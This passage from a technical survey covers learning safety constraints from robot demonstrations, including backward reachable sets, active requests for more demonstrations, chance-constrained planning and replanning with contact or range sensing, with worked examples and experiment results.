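In 2019, Chou and colleagues wrote that their method "generalizes across system dynamics". Their grid experiments show that it works for a point that can change its velocity instantly, a point with momentum and a simple car. But each system learns from its own demonstrations, so the experiments don't show that a constraint learned on one robot can be used on another.

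*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be careful about such transfer. It contains the proof, cited by Yang and Sibai, that inverse constraint learning recovers the whole backward reachable set (the states from which failure is unavoidable), not just the obstacle.

Qadri and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that first finds the best policy without constraints, then trains a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. They assume that both policies act with some randomness and that the learner solves each step exactly. Under these assumptions, they prove that the classifier labels as forbidden exactly the states from which the expert could not have avoided failure.

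In the running example, the learned set is unsafe for a robot with half the demonstrator's acceleration. Suppose the demonstrator's robot can change its velocity by 1 unit per second each second. At (1, 4), moving right at 2 units per second, it is 3 units from the box and needs 2 units to stop, so this state is outside the backward reachable set. The slower-accelerating robot needs 4 units to stop and can't steer around the box in time, so from the same state it is certain to crash. A controller that looks only a short way ahead and relies on the learned set would let this robot enter that state.

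The learned set is too strict for a robot with twice the acceleration. At (2.5, 4), moving right at the same speed, this robot is 1.5 units from the box and needs only 1 unit to stop. The learned set forbids this state because the demonstrator's robot could not have avoided the box from there. Disturbances can cause similar errors, because Qadri and colleagues define the set for the worst disturbance the robot might meet. A set learned in calm air may be too small in strong wind.

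The weaker robot can still use the learned set if it plans its whole motion with a correct model of its own dynamics, because a complete plan that stays outside the set and ends at rest misses the obstacle, whichever robot carries it out. It is unsafe to assume that a robot outside the set can always stay outside.

The method of Chou and colleagues can learn the obstacle without the stopping distance, but this depends on the parameterization. If the family of constraints allowed the forbidden region to depend on speed, both the obstacle and the backward reachable set could be consistent with the demonstrations. The states that only the backward reachable set forbids would then be ambiguous, so G would be smaller, but G would still lie inside the true safe set.

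*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* certifies policies based only on their expected totals, so the certified set stays valid under new dynamics as long as the limits on those totals stay the same. But a robot with weaker controls may be unable to achieve any of the certified totals, and would then have no certified policy.

### Which extra demonstrations help most?

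When G doesn't serve a new pair, the learner can ask for another demonstration. In their 2020 paper on uncertain costs, Chou and colleagues proposed choosing such requests actively as future work. Qiu and colleagues developed a method for this in 2025, using a Gaussian process in place of the consistent set. It repeats the following steps:

1. Find the states where existing demonstrations press against the unknown constraint, estimate the slope of the constraint there, and fit the Gaussian process to these data.
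2. Draw several possible constraints from the Gaussian process.
3. On the boundary of each sampled constraint, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest route between them is likely to touch the boundary near that point.
5. Obtain a demonstration for that pair and add it to the data.

In the fourth step, the obstacle's boundary could bulge outwards or curve inwards, so the learner requests demonstrations between two pairs of points, one for each case. For an outward bulge, it moves slightly into the obstacle, draws a line parallel to the surface, and picks the nearest points on either side that it considers safe. A demonstrator travelling between them has to bend around the bulge. For an inward curve, the learner searches along a line perpendicular to the surface instead.

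Qiu and colleagues compared this method with one that picks starts and goals at random. They measured the share of random points that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| System | Obstacle | Points tested | Chosen requests | Random requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | first shape | 2,500 | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot | second shape | 2,500 | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot | third shape | 2,500 | 99.56% | 94.92% |
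| Point with momentum, on a plane | first shape | 2,500 | 99.52% | 99.00% |
| Point with momentum, on a plane | second shape | 2,500 | 99.60% | 98.68% |
| Point with momentum, on a plane | third shape | 2,500 | 99.56% | 96.52% |
| Point with momentum, on a plane | rectangle | 2,500 | 97.62% | 96.92% |
| Point with momentum, in three dimensions | three overlapping ellipsoids | 2,500 | 99.14% | 97.24% |
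| Quadrotor | hourglass | 27,000 | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadrotor, choosing the requests cut the share of misclassified points from 5.77% to 0.81%. The rectangle had the smallest relative improvement, from 3.08% to 2.38%. Qiu and colleagues also report better results with a seven-jointed arm, both in simulation and on hardware, but they give no accuracy figures because its seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

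These results measure the map's accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues don't report how many new start and goal pairs a planner could solve with it. A few misclassified points could block the only passage on the map or add one that doesn't exist. The Gaussian process also gives probabilities, so classifying a point as safe doesn't certify it.

Some requests may be impossible to fulfil. Qiu and colleagues require an estimated probability of being safe of only 0.55 for most requested endpoints and 0.3 for one, so a requested start may lie inside an obstacle, where no safe demonstration can begin.

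The request that reduces uncertainty most may not help a certified-safe planner most. Suppose the robot in variant A can request one globally optimal demonstration before it travels from (2, 7) to (8, 7). The table compares three requests by the width of the range of h that remains possible and by the performance lost on the new task, both averaged over the initial belief about h.

| Requested demonstration | Remaining range of h | Average loss on the new task |
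|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.72 |
| (2, 5) to (8, 5) | 1.8 | 1.74 |
| (2, 9) to (8, 9) | 3.4 | 1.09 |
| (2, 7) to (8, 7) | 1.0 | 0 |

Requesting a demonstration of the new task leaves the least uncertainty about h and the smallest loss, but the robot can then just copy that demonstration. Of the other two requests, the lower one leaves roughly half as much uncertainty about h, but the higher one leaves a smaller loss. If h is below 7, the lower demonstration goes over the box and reveals its exact height. Otherwise, it goes under the box and certifies nothing new above it. A route over the box exists with probability 4/5, and the higher demonstration certifies one whenever it exists.

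Qiu and colleagues' criterion would probably undervalue the higher request. It counts uncertainty only at states where the demonstration presses against the constraint, and a straight run along y = 9 touches the box only if h is exactly 9. Their Gaussian process also doesn't use a demonstration's other states as data, although a certified-safe planner can use all of them.

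## What does a planner gain by accepting a bounded risk?

A single consistent θ that makes a state unsafe keeps it out of the certified-safe region G, however unlikely that θ is. In variant A of the running example, boxes that extend above y = 9 have a probability of only 0.2 under the belief, but they alone force the robot to go under the box. A planner that accepts a risk of 0.2 can disregard them and go over the top.

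### A limit on the risk of the whole plan

To measure risk, the planner uses the belief over the consistent set F, written b(θ). For a plan ξ, let Θₛ be the set of all θ in F under which every state on ξ is safe. The probability that the plan is safe is the share of the belief that falls in this set:

Pr(ξ safe) = ∫ b(θ) dθ, with the integral running over Θₛ.

The chance constraint requires this probability to be at least 1 − ε. In their 2020 paper on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues minimise the task cost subject to this constraint and the known constraints.

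In variant A, a path that crosses over the box at height k breaks the constraint if h is above k, which has probability (10 − k)/5.

| Route from (2, 7) to (8, 7) | Length | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under the box | 10.94 | 0 |
| Over, at y = 9 | 7.66 | 0.2 |
| Over, at y = 8 | 6.47 | 0.4 |
| Straight line, at y = 7 | 6.00 | 0.6 |

Accepting the first 0.2 of risk shortens the path by about 3.3 units, the next 0.2 by 1.2 and the last 0.2 by 0.5. A risk limit below 0.2 saves nothing, because the robot can't go higher than y = 9. If the damage from a collision is equivalent to D extra units of length, going over at y = 9 beats going under only if D is less than about 16, and dropping from y = 9 to y = 8 is worthwhile only if D is less than about 6.

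In variant C, no certified route exists, so a planner can find a plan only by accepting some risk. A planner with a limit of ε = 0.1 would still refuse the task, because the lowest possible risk is 0.2, at y = 9.

### Why the planner can't test states one at a time

If ε is zero, the plan must be safe under every θ in F, ignoring sets of candidates with zero probability. This holds exactly when each state in the plan is safe under every θ in F, so the planner can check each state separately. The states that pass are those in G.

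This no longer holds once ε is positive. The planner may then disregard some candidates, as long as their total probability along the whole path stays within ε. Suppose a second box stands further along the robot's route, and its top is also uniform on 5 to 10, independently of the first. Crossing either box at y = 9 has a risk of 0.2, and crossing both has a risk of 0.36. With ε = 0.3, a plan may cross either box alone, so a list of permitted states would have to include the states at y = 9 above both. That list would also permit the plan that crosses both boxes, which exceeds the limit, so no list of permitted states can express this chance constraint.

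Variant A is an exception because its candidates are nested, so each taller box covers all the shorter ones. A plan in this variant is exactly as risky as its riskiest state, so testing each state separately works.

Nesting is also an extreme case of correlation. Suppose a plan has five waypoints above the box, all at y = 8. Each is unsafe with probability 0.4, but all five are unsafe in the same event, h > 8, so the plan's risk is 0.4. A planner that treats the waypoints as independent calculates 1 − 0.6⁵, or 0.92. Adding the five risks gives 2.0, a valid upper limit but a useless one, since no probability exceeds 1. Both figures rise if the planner divides the same path into more waypoints, although the true risk doesn't change.

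These errors can cancel the benefit of accepting risk. With ε = 0.4, a planner that assumes independence rejects the crossing at y = 8 and the one at y = 9, whose risk it estimates at 0.67. It sends the robot under the box, for a path cost of 10.94 instead of 6.47.

Assuming independence can also make a plan look safer than it is. In the five-by-five grid, a path through both ambiguous cells is certain to break the constraint. If the last three candidates are equally likely, each cell is unsafe with probability 2/3, and a planner that assumes independence would calculate the path's risk as 8/9 instead of 1.

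Failures are also correlated across trips. If the robot repeats the plan at y = 8 ten times, the probability that it ever breaks the constraint is still 0.4, because the box has the same height each time. But if the first trip fails, the other nine will too.

### Choosing which candidates to satisfy

Chou and colleagues handle the whole-plan condition by choosing the plan and the candidates it satisfies together. Alongside the trajectory, the solver places a fixed number of boxes in parameter space, where each point is one candidate θ. It must meet four conditions:

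- every box lies inside F;
- no two boxes overlap, so that no candidate counts twice;
- the plan is safe under every θ in every box;
- the boxes' total volume is at least (1 − ε) times the volume of F.

With a uniform belief, a subset's share of the volume of F is its probability, so the last condition enforces the chance constraint. In variant A, F is the interval from 5 to 10. For the crossing at y = 8, the solver can choose the interval from 5 to 8, which covers three-fifths of F and gives the correct risk of 0.4.

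Any plan that meets the four conditions also meets the chance constraint. However, the solver may miss the lowest-cost plan that meets the chance constraint, because a few boxes may not cover all the candidates a plan satisfies. Suppose the top and the right edge of an obstacle are both uncertain, so that F is a square, and a straight path runs diagonally past the obstacle's upper right corner. The candidates that leave the path clear might form a triangle covering half the square. One box inside that triangle can cover at most a quarter of the square, two can cover a third and nine can cover 45%. With a single box, the solver therefore calculates the plan's risk as 0.75 when it is 0.5. This approximation never underestimates the risk, but it can make the solver reject a good plan.

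Adding boxes reduces this loss but slows the solver. The volume condition also isn't convex, so Chou and colleagues consider replacing it with a linear one that adds up the side lengths of cubes with the same volumes as the boxes, though this can lose the guarantee. If F has an area of 1 and two boxes each have an area of 1/4, the side lengths add up to 1, so a plan with a risk of 0.5 is treated as having zero risk. One can tighten the linear condition until the plan meets the original constraint, but Chou and colleagues call this cumbersome.

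To search for the safest plan, they instead place the boxes one at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed. This counts the volume correctly, but an early choice can rule out a better combination. Suppose one plan satisfies a box containing 0.4 of the candidate volume, another satisfies two boxes containing 0.3 each, and no plan satisfies all three. Placing the largest box first gives a risk of 0.6, although 0.4 was possible.

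The method has two other versions for users who don't want to fix ε in advance. The first finds the smallest ε for which a plan exists. It sends the robot under the box in variant A and over the crossing at y = 9 in variant C. The second minimises the cost divided by the probability of safety. This ratio is 10.94, 9.57, 10.79 and 15.00 for the four routes in variant A, so the second version chooses the crossing at y = 9.

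If the robot can keep trying, and each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the ratio c/p is the expected total cost. But minimizing the ratio doesn't limit the risk, and the choice can depend on parts of the journey that both routes share. If the robot first had to travel six more units through certified space, the ratio would be 16.94 for the route under the box and 17.07 for the crossing at y = 9, so the planner would choose the certain route under the box. Chou and colleagues used the ratio for the quadrotor maze, where the resulting policy had a far lower cost than the certified plan.

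The quadrotor with a payload had no certified plan within its 30 time steps, so they used the smallest-ε variant. The squared size of the control input was certified safe up to 97.85, and the true limit could be anywhere from there to 100. The safest plan passed over every possible obstacle but exceeded some of the possible control limits. It satisfied 69.1% of the candidate constraints, so its risk was about 0.31. If the limit is uniformly distributed over that range, the plan's squared control input must have peaked at about 98.5. Extracting F took 3.3 seconds and planning took 1.1 seconds, though with a simplified linear model of the quadrotor.

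### Other ways to satisfy a belief

A plan that can't satisfy every candidate has to favour some over others, and a chance constraint is one way to choose. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compare four criteria for choosing in tasks such as setting a table, where the robot has inferred several possible sets of rules. The rules can specify an order, such as placing dishes before cutlery.

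- "Most likely" satisfies the single most probable candidate.
- "Maximum coverage" satisfies as many candidates as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- "Minimum regret" maximises the total probability of the candidates satisfied.
- "Chance constrained" drops the least likely candidates, up to a total probability of δ, and applies minimum regret to the rest.

An invented case separates them. Five candidates have probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.07, and the robot has three possible plans.

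| Plan | Candidates satisfied | Total probability | Criterion that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first | 0.40 | most likely |
| 2 | the second and third | 0.45 | minimum regret; chance constrained with δ = 0.15 |
| 3 | the third, fourth and fifth | 0.35 | maximum coverage |

Applying the minimum regret criterion is the same as finding the smallest feasible ε. Shah and colleagues' chance constrained criterion is much weaker than the chance constraint used in motion planning. With δ = 0.15, it selects plan 2, which fails with probability 0.55, whereas a limit of ε = 0.15 on the whole plan's probability of failure would rule out all three plans.

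Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the candidates come from different experts, and minimum regret when the robot inferred them from demonstrations. They suggest the other two criteria to save computation when a few candidates hold most of the probability. A learned constraint fits the second case, but a planner that uses only minimum regret never refuses a task, however risky the best plan is.

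### Planning against a sample of candidates

The box method needs constraints and dynamics that a mixed-integer solver can handle. For curved constraints or a jointed arm, Chou and colleagues draw a finite number of candidates from the belief and plan against those.

A planner can search for a low-risk path using minimum constraint removal, which looks for the path that violates the fewest constraints. The method is usually applied to movable objects, where each constraint is an object the robot would have to push aside. Here, each constraint corresponds to one sampled θ, and the share of samples that a path violates estimates its risk. Each sample counts once, even if the path violates it ten times, so the method correctly handles correlation between violations along the path.

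Counting each candidate constraint once makes the search hard. An ordinary shortest-path search keeps only the shortest route to each place, but minimum constraint removal may have to keep several, because its search state combines the robot's configuration with the set of constraints violated so far (*Fully Persistent Spatial Data Structures for Efficient Queries in Path-Dependent Motion Planning Applications*, 2022). In *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning*, Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2026) give an example in which the best route to a halfway point violates constraints 3 and 4, and the best route onward violates 1, 2 and 3, for a total of four. Another path through the same point violates only 1, 2 and 3, but a search that kept only the best route to that point could miss it.

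The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2023) shows that this holds even if each obstacle overlaps only a constant number of others. The faster method in their 2026 paper found the best answer in three of six benchmarks. In the rest it selected up to 31.25% more obstacles than necessary, and it ran between 3.4 and 33.7 times faster than exact search. With the same percentage of excess violations, a risk planner could return a plan that violates 21 of 100 sampled candidates when a plan that violates only 16 was possible.

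Chou and colleagues' other sampled method is the Blindfolded Traveler's Problem. A robot moves along a network in which each edge has a cost and a probability of being clear, and it discovers a blockage only by running into it. They approximate the best policy with an ordinary shortest-path search that uses the edge weight

c(e) − β log p(e),

where p(e) is the probability that the edge is clear and β sets the price of risk. (The main text of the paper omits the logarithm, which would reward a path for every extra safe edge.)

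Adding logarithms along a path is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so this weight treats the edges as independent. Five edges at y = 8 in variant A would be penalized as if their combined risk were 0.92. The search is simpler than minimum constraint removal because the edge weights can be added, but it ignores the correlation between edges in a plan. It was still slow, taking 5 to 20 minutes on an arm's network of 5,000 vertices with 100 sampled candidates.

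Neither method guarantees that a plan meets the chance constraint, because the result depends on which candidates the planner draws. In the experiment with a curved constraint, the planned route violated one of 100 samples, which suggests a risk of 1%. Even if the route had been fixed before sampling, one violation in 100 would be compatible with a true risk of nearly 5%. The planner also chose the route because it did well on those samples, so the true risk is probably higher than 1%.

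### The Gaussian process planner

In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson represent the belief as a Gaussian process, so they don't need to sample candidates. Each state has a normally distributed constraint value and is safe if that value is zero or less. Nobody has to specify the obstacle's shape. The learner takes boundary points and slopes from the KKT conditions, as Qiu and colleagues later did, and keeps only the points where those conditions determine a unique slope direction.

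The planner grows a tree of motions from the start. Each time it considers a new state, it takes the whole path from the root to that state and does the following:

1. It calculates the mean constraint value at each of the K states on the path, and the covariances between them.
2. It calculates the probability that all K values are zero or less, using the K-dimensional normal distribution.
3. It adds the new state only if this probability is at least 1 − ε.

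The covariances account for the correlation between states, so neighbouring states share most of their risk. If a path had 50 independent states, each would have to be safe with probability 0.998 for the whole path to be safe with probability 0.9. Extending a path can only lower its probability of safety, so a branch that fails the test can't pass it later. The planner stops at the first path that reaches the goal and doesn't look for a lower-cost one.

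Chou, Wang and Berenson compared the learned constraint with a neural network and with a union of boxes fitted by the earlier KKT method. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of states wrongly classified as safe, then the percentage wrongly classified as unsafe. In the third column, a state counts as safe only if its mean value is at least one standard deviation below zero.

| Constraint | Gaussian process, mean | Gaussian process, with margin | Boxes | Neural network |
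|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a cup, on a plane | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 1.29 | 22.62 / 5.28 | 52.71 / 0.00 |
| Hills, for a car | 1.74 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 58.76 | 5.95 / 0.12 | 15.56 / 0.00 |
| Two boxes, for a quadrotor | 3.23 / 1.65 | 0.46 / 81.15 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 10.86 / 0.00 |
| Tree, for a quadrotor | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.06 / 11.11 | 14.87 / 0.16 | 23.43 / 0.00 |
| Obstacle, for a three-link arm | 1.40 / 0.66 | 0.16 / 57.29 | 17.18 / 0.81 | 15.03 / 0.15 |

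The box method was perfect when the obstacle consisted of two boxes and the learner had this information. On the other shapes, it had too few boxes, and in three cases it reached a time limit of one to six hours. The Gaussian process made far fewer dangerous errors on those other shapes.

This flexibility leads the planner to exclude many safe states, as the third column shows. The planner required a probability of 0.9 that the whole path was safe, so every state on the path had to be safe with at least that probability, which takes a margin of 1.28 standard deviations. It therefore excluded at least as many safe states as the third column shows, which is more than half of all states for the car and the arm. Even with an accepted risk of 0.1, the planner could not go far from the data, because its uncertainty grows quickly there without an assumed shape. Chou, Wang and Berenson acknowledge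 that its plans stay near the demonstrations and may restrict the robot needlessly.

They don't report how often the planner succeeds or how often its plans are safe, and they don't run a competing planner. They show five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor near the tree, and all eleven obeyed the true constraint. This is consistent with the promised 90%, but eleven plans are too few to confirm it, because all eleven would be safe about 9% of the time even if only 80% of plans were safe. Planning took between 90 seconds and 3 minutes on average.

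### How much depends on the prior

G depends only on which candidates are in F, but a risk estimate also depends on how likely each candidate is. In Chou and colleagues' model, demonstrations only eliminate candidates, so the relative probabilities of the remaining candidates come entirely from the prior.

Besides the uniform prior, they try one that makes each box-shaped obstacle likely in proportion to its size, the product of its side lengths. In their example, the demonstration reveals the left, right and bottom edges of a box but not the top, as in variant A. The plans keep further away from the uncertain top edge. The box method can use this prior because its integral over any box of parameters has a simple formula, which many other priors lack.

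The table shows both priors applied to variant A, along with two other changes. In the third row, the learner is given only an upper bound of y = 12 on the top. In the fourth, it assumes the demonstration is locally but not globally optimal.

| Belief about h | Risk at y = 9 | Risk at y = 8 | Risk at y = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 5 to 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weighted by size, on 5 to 10 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
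| Uniform on 5 to 12 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Uniform on 3 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The certified route is the same in every row. A planner with ε = 0.25 crosses at y = 9 with the first prior but goes under the box with the second and third. The demonstration does not favour either of the first two priors over the other, so the choice between a path of 7.66 and one of 10.94 depends on a judgement about how large obstacles usually are.

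The fourth row is the most troubling. Assuming less about the demonstrator adds candidates to F, which can never enlarge G. But the candidates added here are all low boxes that the robot would clear easily, so they reduce the probability of the tall ones and make every crossing look safer. Assuming less can therefore lead a planner that relies on a belief to accept crossings it would otherwise reject, which cannot happen with a planner that certifies states.

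A risk bound also covers only the uncertainty inside F. The unseen crate to the left of the box has probability zero under all four beliefs, so a plan that runs through it can have a calculated risk of zero.

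## What changes when the robot can sense and replan?

A robot with sensors doesn't have to settle its whole route before it leaves. Its observations on the way can rule out candidate constraints, so the consistent set F shrinks and the certified-safe region G can grow. A passage that is ambiguous at the start may be certified by the time the robot gets there.

### Plan, act, update, plan again

In their 2020 paper on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues repeat four steps until the robot reaches its goal:

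1. Plan a trajectory using the current belief.
2. Carry out the next part of it and record what the sensors detect.
3. Remove every θ that contradicts the observations from F, and rescale the belief over the rest.
4. Plan again, and switch to the new plan if the old one is now unsafe or no longer the best.

From each observation, the robot learns that at least one state in a set is safe, or that at least one is unsafe. The set contains a single state if the sensor is exact, and more if the sensor detects a collision but can't locate it. After an "unsafe" observation, the robot keeps a candidate θ if θ forbids at least one state in the set. Accurate observations never rule out the true parameters θ*, so if θ* was in F at the start, the proof that G is safe still holds after each update.

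Suppose the robot in variant A of the running example has a sensor that shows, once it reaches (4, 9), whether the passage over the box is open at y = 9. The passage is open with probability 0.8. If it is, the robot continues over the box, and its whole route has length 7.66. If not, the robot goes down the side of the box to (4, 3) and passes underneath, for a total of 15.30. The expected length is

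0.8 × 7.66 + 0.2 × 15.30 = 9.19,

compared with 10.94 for the certified route. The robot never collides, because it enters the passage only after the sensor has shown it to be open.

Going to look shortens the expected route only if the passage is open with probability above 0.57. If h is uniform on 5 to 12, that probability is 4/7 and the expected length is 10.93, so looking barely shortens the route. But if the prior is wrong, a robot that looks first only travels farther than necessary, while one that relies on a chance constraint and crosses without looking would collide more often.

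In variant C, this sensor lets the robot complete the task whenever a safe route exists. If the passage is closed, the robot returns to its start, having wasted 5.66 units.

The robot can also use an observation to learn about places it hasn't visited. In their experiment with a curved constraint, Chou and colleagues prepared for a possible collision at one point on the right of the map. A collision there would rule out the candidates that covered the left side as well, because the same parameters shape both sides. The new plan for that case violated none of the sampled candidates.

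### Where a plan needs branches

A plan that continues differently depending on what the robot observes forms a tree. Chou and colleagues point out that if the robot switches plans only when its current one proves unsafe, the tree needs branches only at ambiguous states. Even some of those branches are unnecessary. If a plan in variant A has five waypoints above the box at y = 9, only the first needs a contingency plan. Once the robot finds that waypoint safe, it knows h is at most 9, so the other four are safe too.

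With so few branches, the planner can prepare the contingency plans before the trip if it makes three simplifications. It assumes that no unmodelled obstacle will appear, since otherwise every state would be ambiguous. It also reduces the sensor's possible readings to a finite list and stops branching at a certain depth. If these simplifications are unsuitable, the robot has to compute new plans during the trip.

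*Contingent planning* is the general problem of planning with unknown facts and with actions that reveal them. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes two approaches to it. Offline solvers build the complete tree in advance. Online replanners, which include optimistic planners, assume values for the unknown facts, follow the resulting plan until an observation contradicts it, and then plan again.

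Replanning uses information that the robot happens to receive, but doesn't seek it out. In variant A, a robot that always takes the least risky plan goes straight under the box and never learns whether the top was open. To choose the trip to (4, 9) deliberately, the planner has to weigh both outcomes before the robot leaves. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2026) does this with trees that have a shared trunk up to the observation and a branch for each outcome. It optimises the trunk and branches together, so the path before the observation depends on where each branch has to go. The method suits a moderate number of distinct hypotheses, such as "open" and "closed". To use it for an unknown height, one would first have to group the possible heights.

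The planner must also decide when to branch. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that branching early is dangerous if it happens before the robot can tell which case it faces. If the branch is postponed beyond the end of the plan, one sequence of controls has to work in every case, as a certified-safe planner requires. The latest safe time to branch is the last moment when the shared part of the plan still allows a safe continuation in every case.

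### Contact or sensing at range

A robot can detect contact with a bump sensor or by measuring unexpected torque in its joints. If the constraint forbids contact, a robot with only these methods can't detect an obstacle without breaking the constraint. A ranged sensor such as LiDAR can detect the obstacle before the robot touches it.

The table compares five ways of making the trip in variant A. The optimistic robot starts along the straight line at y = 7 and moves up half a unit after each collision. A sensor with a range of 2.83 can detect the left side of the box from y = 5 to y = 9 before the robot moves, so the robot can take the shortest safe route immediately.

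| Method | Expected length | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Certified route, no sensing | 10.94 | 0 |
| Look from (4, 9), then decide | 9.19 | 0 |
| Try to cross at y = 9, detect a blockage by contact | 9.19 | 0.2 |
| Optimistic, detect blockages by contact | 8.76 | 2.0 |
| See the side of the box from the start | 7.22 | 0 |

The optimistic robot's expected route is slightly shorter than that of the robot that tries y = 9 first, but the optimistic robot has ten times as many collisions. After hitting the box at y = 7, it tries y = 7.5, although that height has only a one-in-six chance of being clear under the belief.

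Contact isn't always a violation. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) lets a robot touch surfaces and uses the contact to reduce uncertainty about the robot's position, although it assumes a perfect map. Robots also can't sense every constraint at range. For example, LiDAR can detect a wall but not how much control effort a payload allows. Qiu and colleagues request more demonstrations instead of learning from violations.

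### Entering ambiguous space without colliding

A ranged sensor prevents collisions only if the robot can still stop when it sees an obstacle. In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) build their planner around inevitable collision states, from which the robot cannot avoid a collision whatever it does. Together, these states form the backward reachable set. They show that a safe policy must never enter a state from which a collision would be inevitable if all unobserved space were blocked, because the robot's observations can't rule out that it is.

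This limits speed even where there are no obstacles, because the robot must confirm that the space ahead is empty while it can still stop. In one of their examples, a robot can't safely travel at top speed because its stopping distance at that speed is longer than its sensing range. At the acceleration assumed earlier, the robot in the running example needs v²/2 units to stop from speed v. With a sensing range of 2 units, it can travel at up to 2 units per second if it reacts instantly, but only 1.56 if it takes half a second to react.

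Janson and colleagues let the planner use any guess about unobserved space when it chooses a direction, because a wrong guess can lengthen the route but can't cause a collision. Chou and colleagues used an adapted version of this planner as the optimistic baseline in their maze experiment.

Their own maze planner imposes three conditions on every ambiguous state in a plan:

- **Range.** The robot must come within two metres of the state, the range of its LiDAR, at an earlier point in the plan.
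- **Line of sight.** No other obstacle may block the view from that earlier point. The planner checks ten points along the line, and each must be certain to satisfy every constraint except the one that makes the state ambiguous.
- **Braking.** Two time steps before the ambiguous state, the robot must have a trajectory that brings it to rest without violating any candidate constraint.

The braking trajectory therefore lies entirely in G. Similarly, FASTER, a planner described in *SCRAMPPI* (2026), keeps a backup trajectory that stays in known free space and ends at rest.

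The three conditions protect the robot only from obstacles that the learner treats as possible. The unseen crate in the earlier example lies in certified space, so the planner doesn't require the robot to be able to brake there. Applying the rule of Janson and colleagues everywhere would protect the robot from the crate too, but would force it to slow down even in space that really is safe.

### A quadrotor with a payload of unknown weight

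Chou and colleagues tested the closed loop on the quadrotor whose payload made its control limit unknown. One demonstration had also left the obstacle's extent uncertain. The quadrotor had a bump sensor and a torque sensor, so it could discover a violation only by committing one. Its first plan, described earlier, had a risk of about 0.31. Four contingency plans followed, one for each further violation.

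Chou and colleagues report the share of the remaining candidates that each plan satisfies, which lets us calculate how many violations to expect. For example, the probability of exactly one violation is (1 − 0.6910) × 0.5490, or about 17%.

| Plan that reaches the goal | Violations before then | Share of remaining candidates satisfied | Probability of this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 0 | 69.10% | 69.10% |
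| Contingency 1 | 1 | 54.90% | 16.96% |
| Contingency 2 | 2 | 56.33% | 7.85% |
| Contingency 3 | 3 | 73.91% | 4.50% |
| Contingency 4 | 4 | 98.00% | 1.56% |

The remaining 0.03% of cases involve at least five violations. The mean number of violations is about 0.525, with a standard deviation of 0.93. In simulation, Chou and colleagues measured 0.54 ± 0.94, and a histogram of 500,000 trials closely matched the predicted distribution.

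The first contingency plan satisfies a smaller share of candidates than the initial plan. The initial plan clears every possible obstacle, so if it fails, the control limit must be low. The quadrotor then has to get past the obstacles with less control effort.

They compared the policy with two others. The "scenario approach" draws candidate constraints one at a time and plans to satisfy all those drawn so far. When no such plan exists, it uses the last plan it found. It averaged 1.30 ± 1.36 violations. The optimistic planner avoided only the certified-unsafe region, plus a margin of 0.5, and averaged 9.10 ± 4.65 violations.

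Chou and colleagues also show two individual runs.

| True limit on the squared control input | Belief-based policy | Scenario approach | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.27 | 1 violation | 6 | 25 |
| 98.55 | 0 violations | 4 | 15 |

These runs are consistent with the earlier estimate that the first plan's squared control input peaked at about 98.5. Both baselines did much worse in these runs than on average, so the policy's advantage looks larger here than it typically is.

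As in the maze experiment, the true constraints were drawn from the policy's own belief, so its prior was correct. The policy still violated a constraint in about 31% of trials. Replanning reduces later violations but can't prevent the first one when the robot can detect a constraint only by violating it.

### An arm that finds an obstacle by touch

In the other closed-loop experiment with contact sensing, a simulated seven-jointed arm beside a storage rack had to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations had revealed part of the shelf, which the learner represented as one box with six parameters. A joint torque above its limit showed only that something was touching the arm beyond that joint.

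The planner drew 100 candidates from the belief and chose a path that swung around and over the region where the shelf might be. On the way, the arm hit a box on the lower shelf that wasn't in the model. The contact could have been anywhere on the end effector, so the learner recorded 300 points there, at least one of which had to be unsafe. It also recorded safe samples from the space the arm had already passed through.

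No single box was consistent with both these observations and the demonstrations, so the learner switched to two boxes, with 12 parameters, and recomputed F. Using 100 new candidates, it planned a path further from the rack, and the arm reached its goal.

| Method | Path cost (radians) |
|---|---|
| Belief-based policy, synthetic demonstrations | 8.19 |
| Belief-based policy, imperfect human demonstrations | 7.78 |
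| Planner without demonstrations or the box assumption | 18.24 |
| Optimistic planner | 143.31 |

After each contact, the planner without demonstrations stored the set of small volumes that could contain the obstacle, called a "collision hypothesis set". It inferred nothing beyond those volumes, so it needed several collisions to locate the shelf. This planner lacked both the demonstrations and the box assumption, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

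The optimistic planner had 17 times the path cost of the belief-based policy because it removed only the connection that had just failed from its network of possible motions, then tried similar motions that were likely to hit the same shelf. The comparison uses a single figure for each method from one task, with no measure of variation.

Sensing can reveal a wrong parameterization, as the change from one box to two shows. In the crate example, sensing the crate would leave F empty, which would indicate that the learner needs to add a box. But with contact sensing, the robot has to hit the crate first, and the guarantee for G is invalid until then.

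### What an update costs

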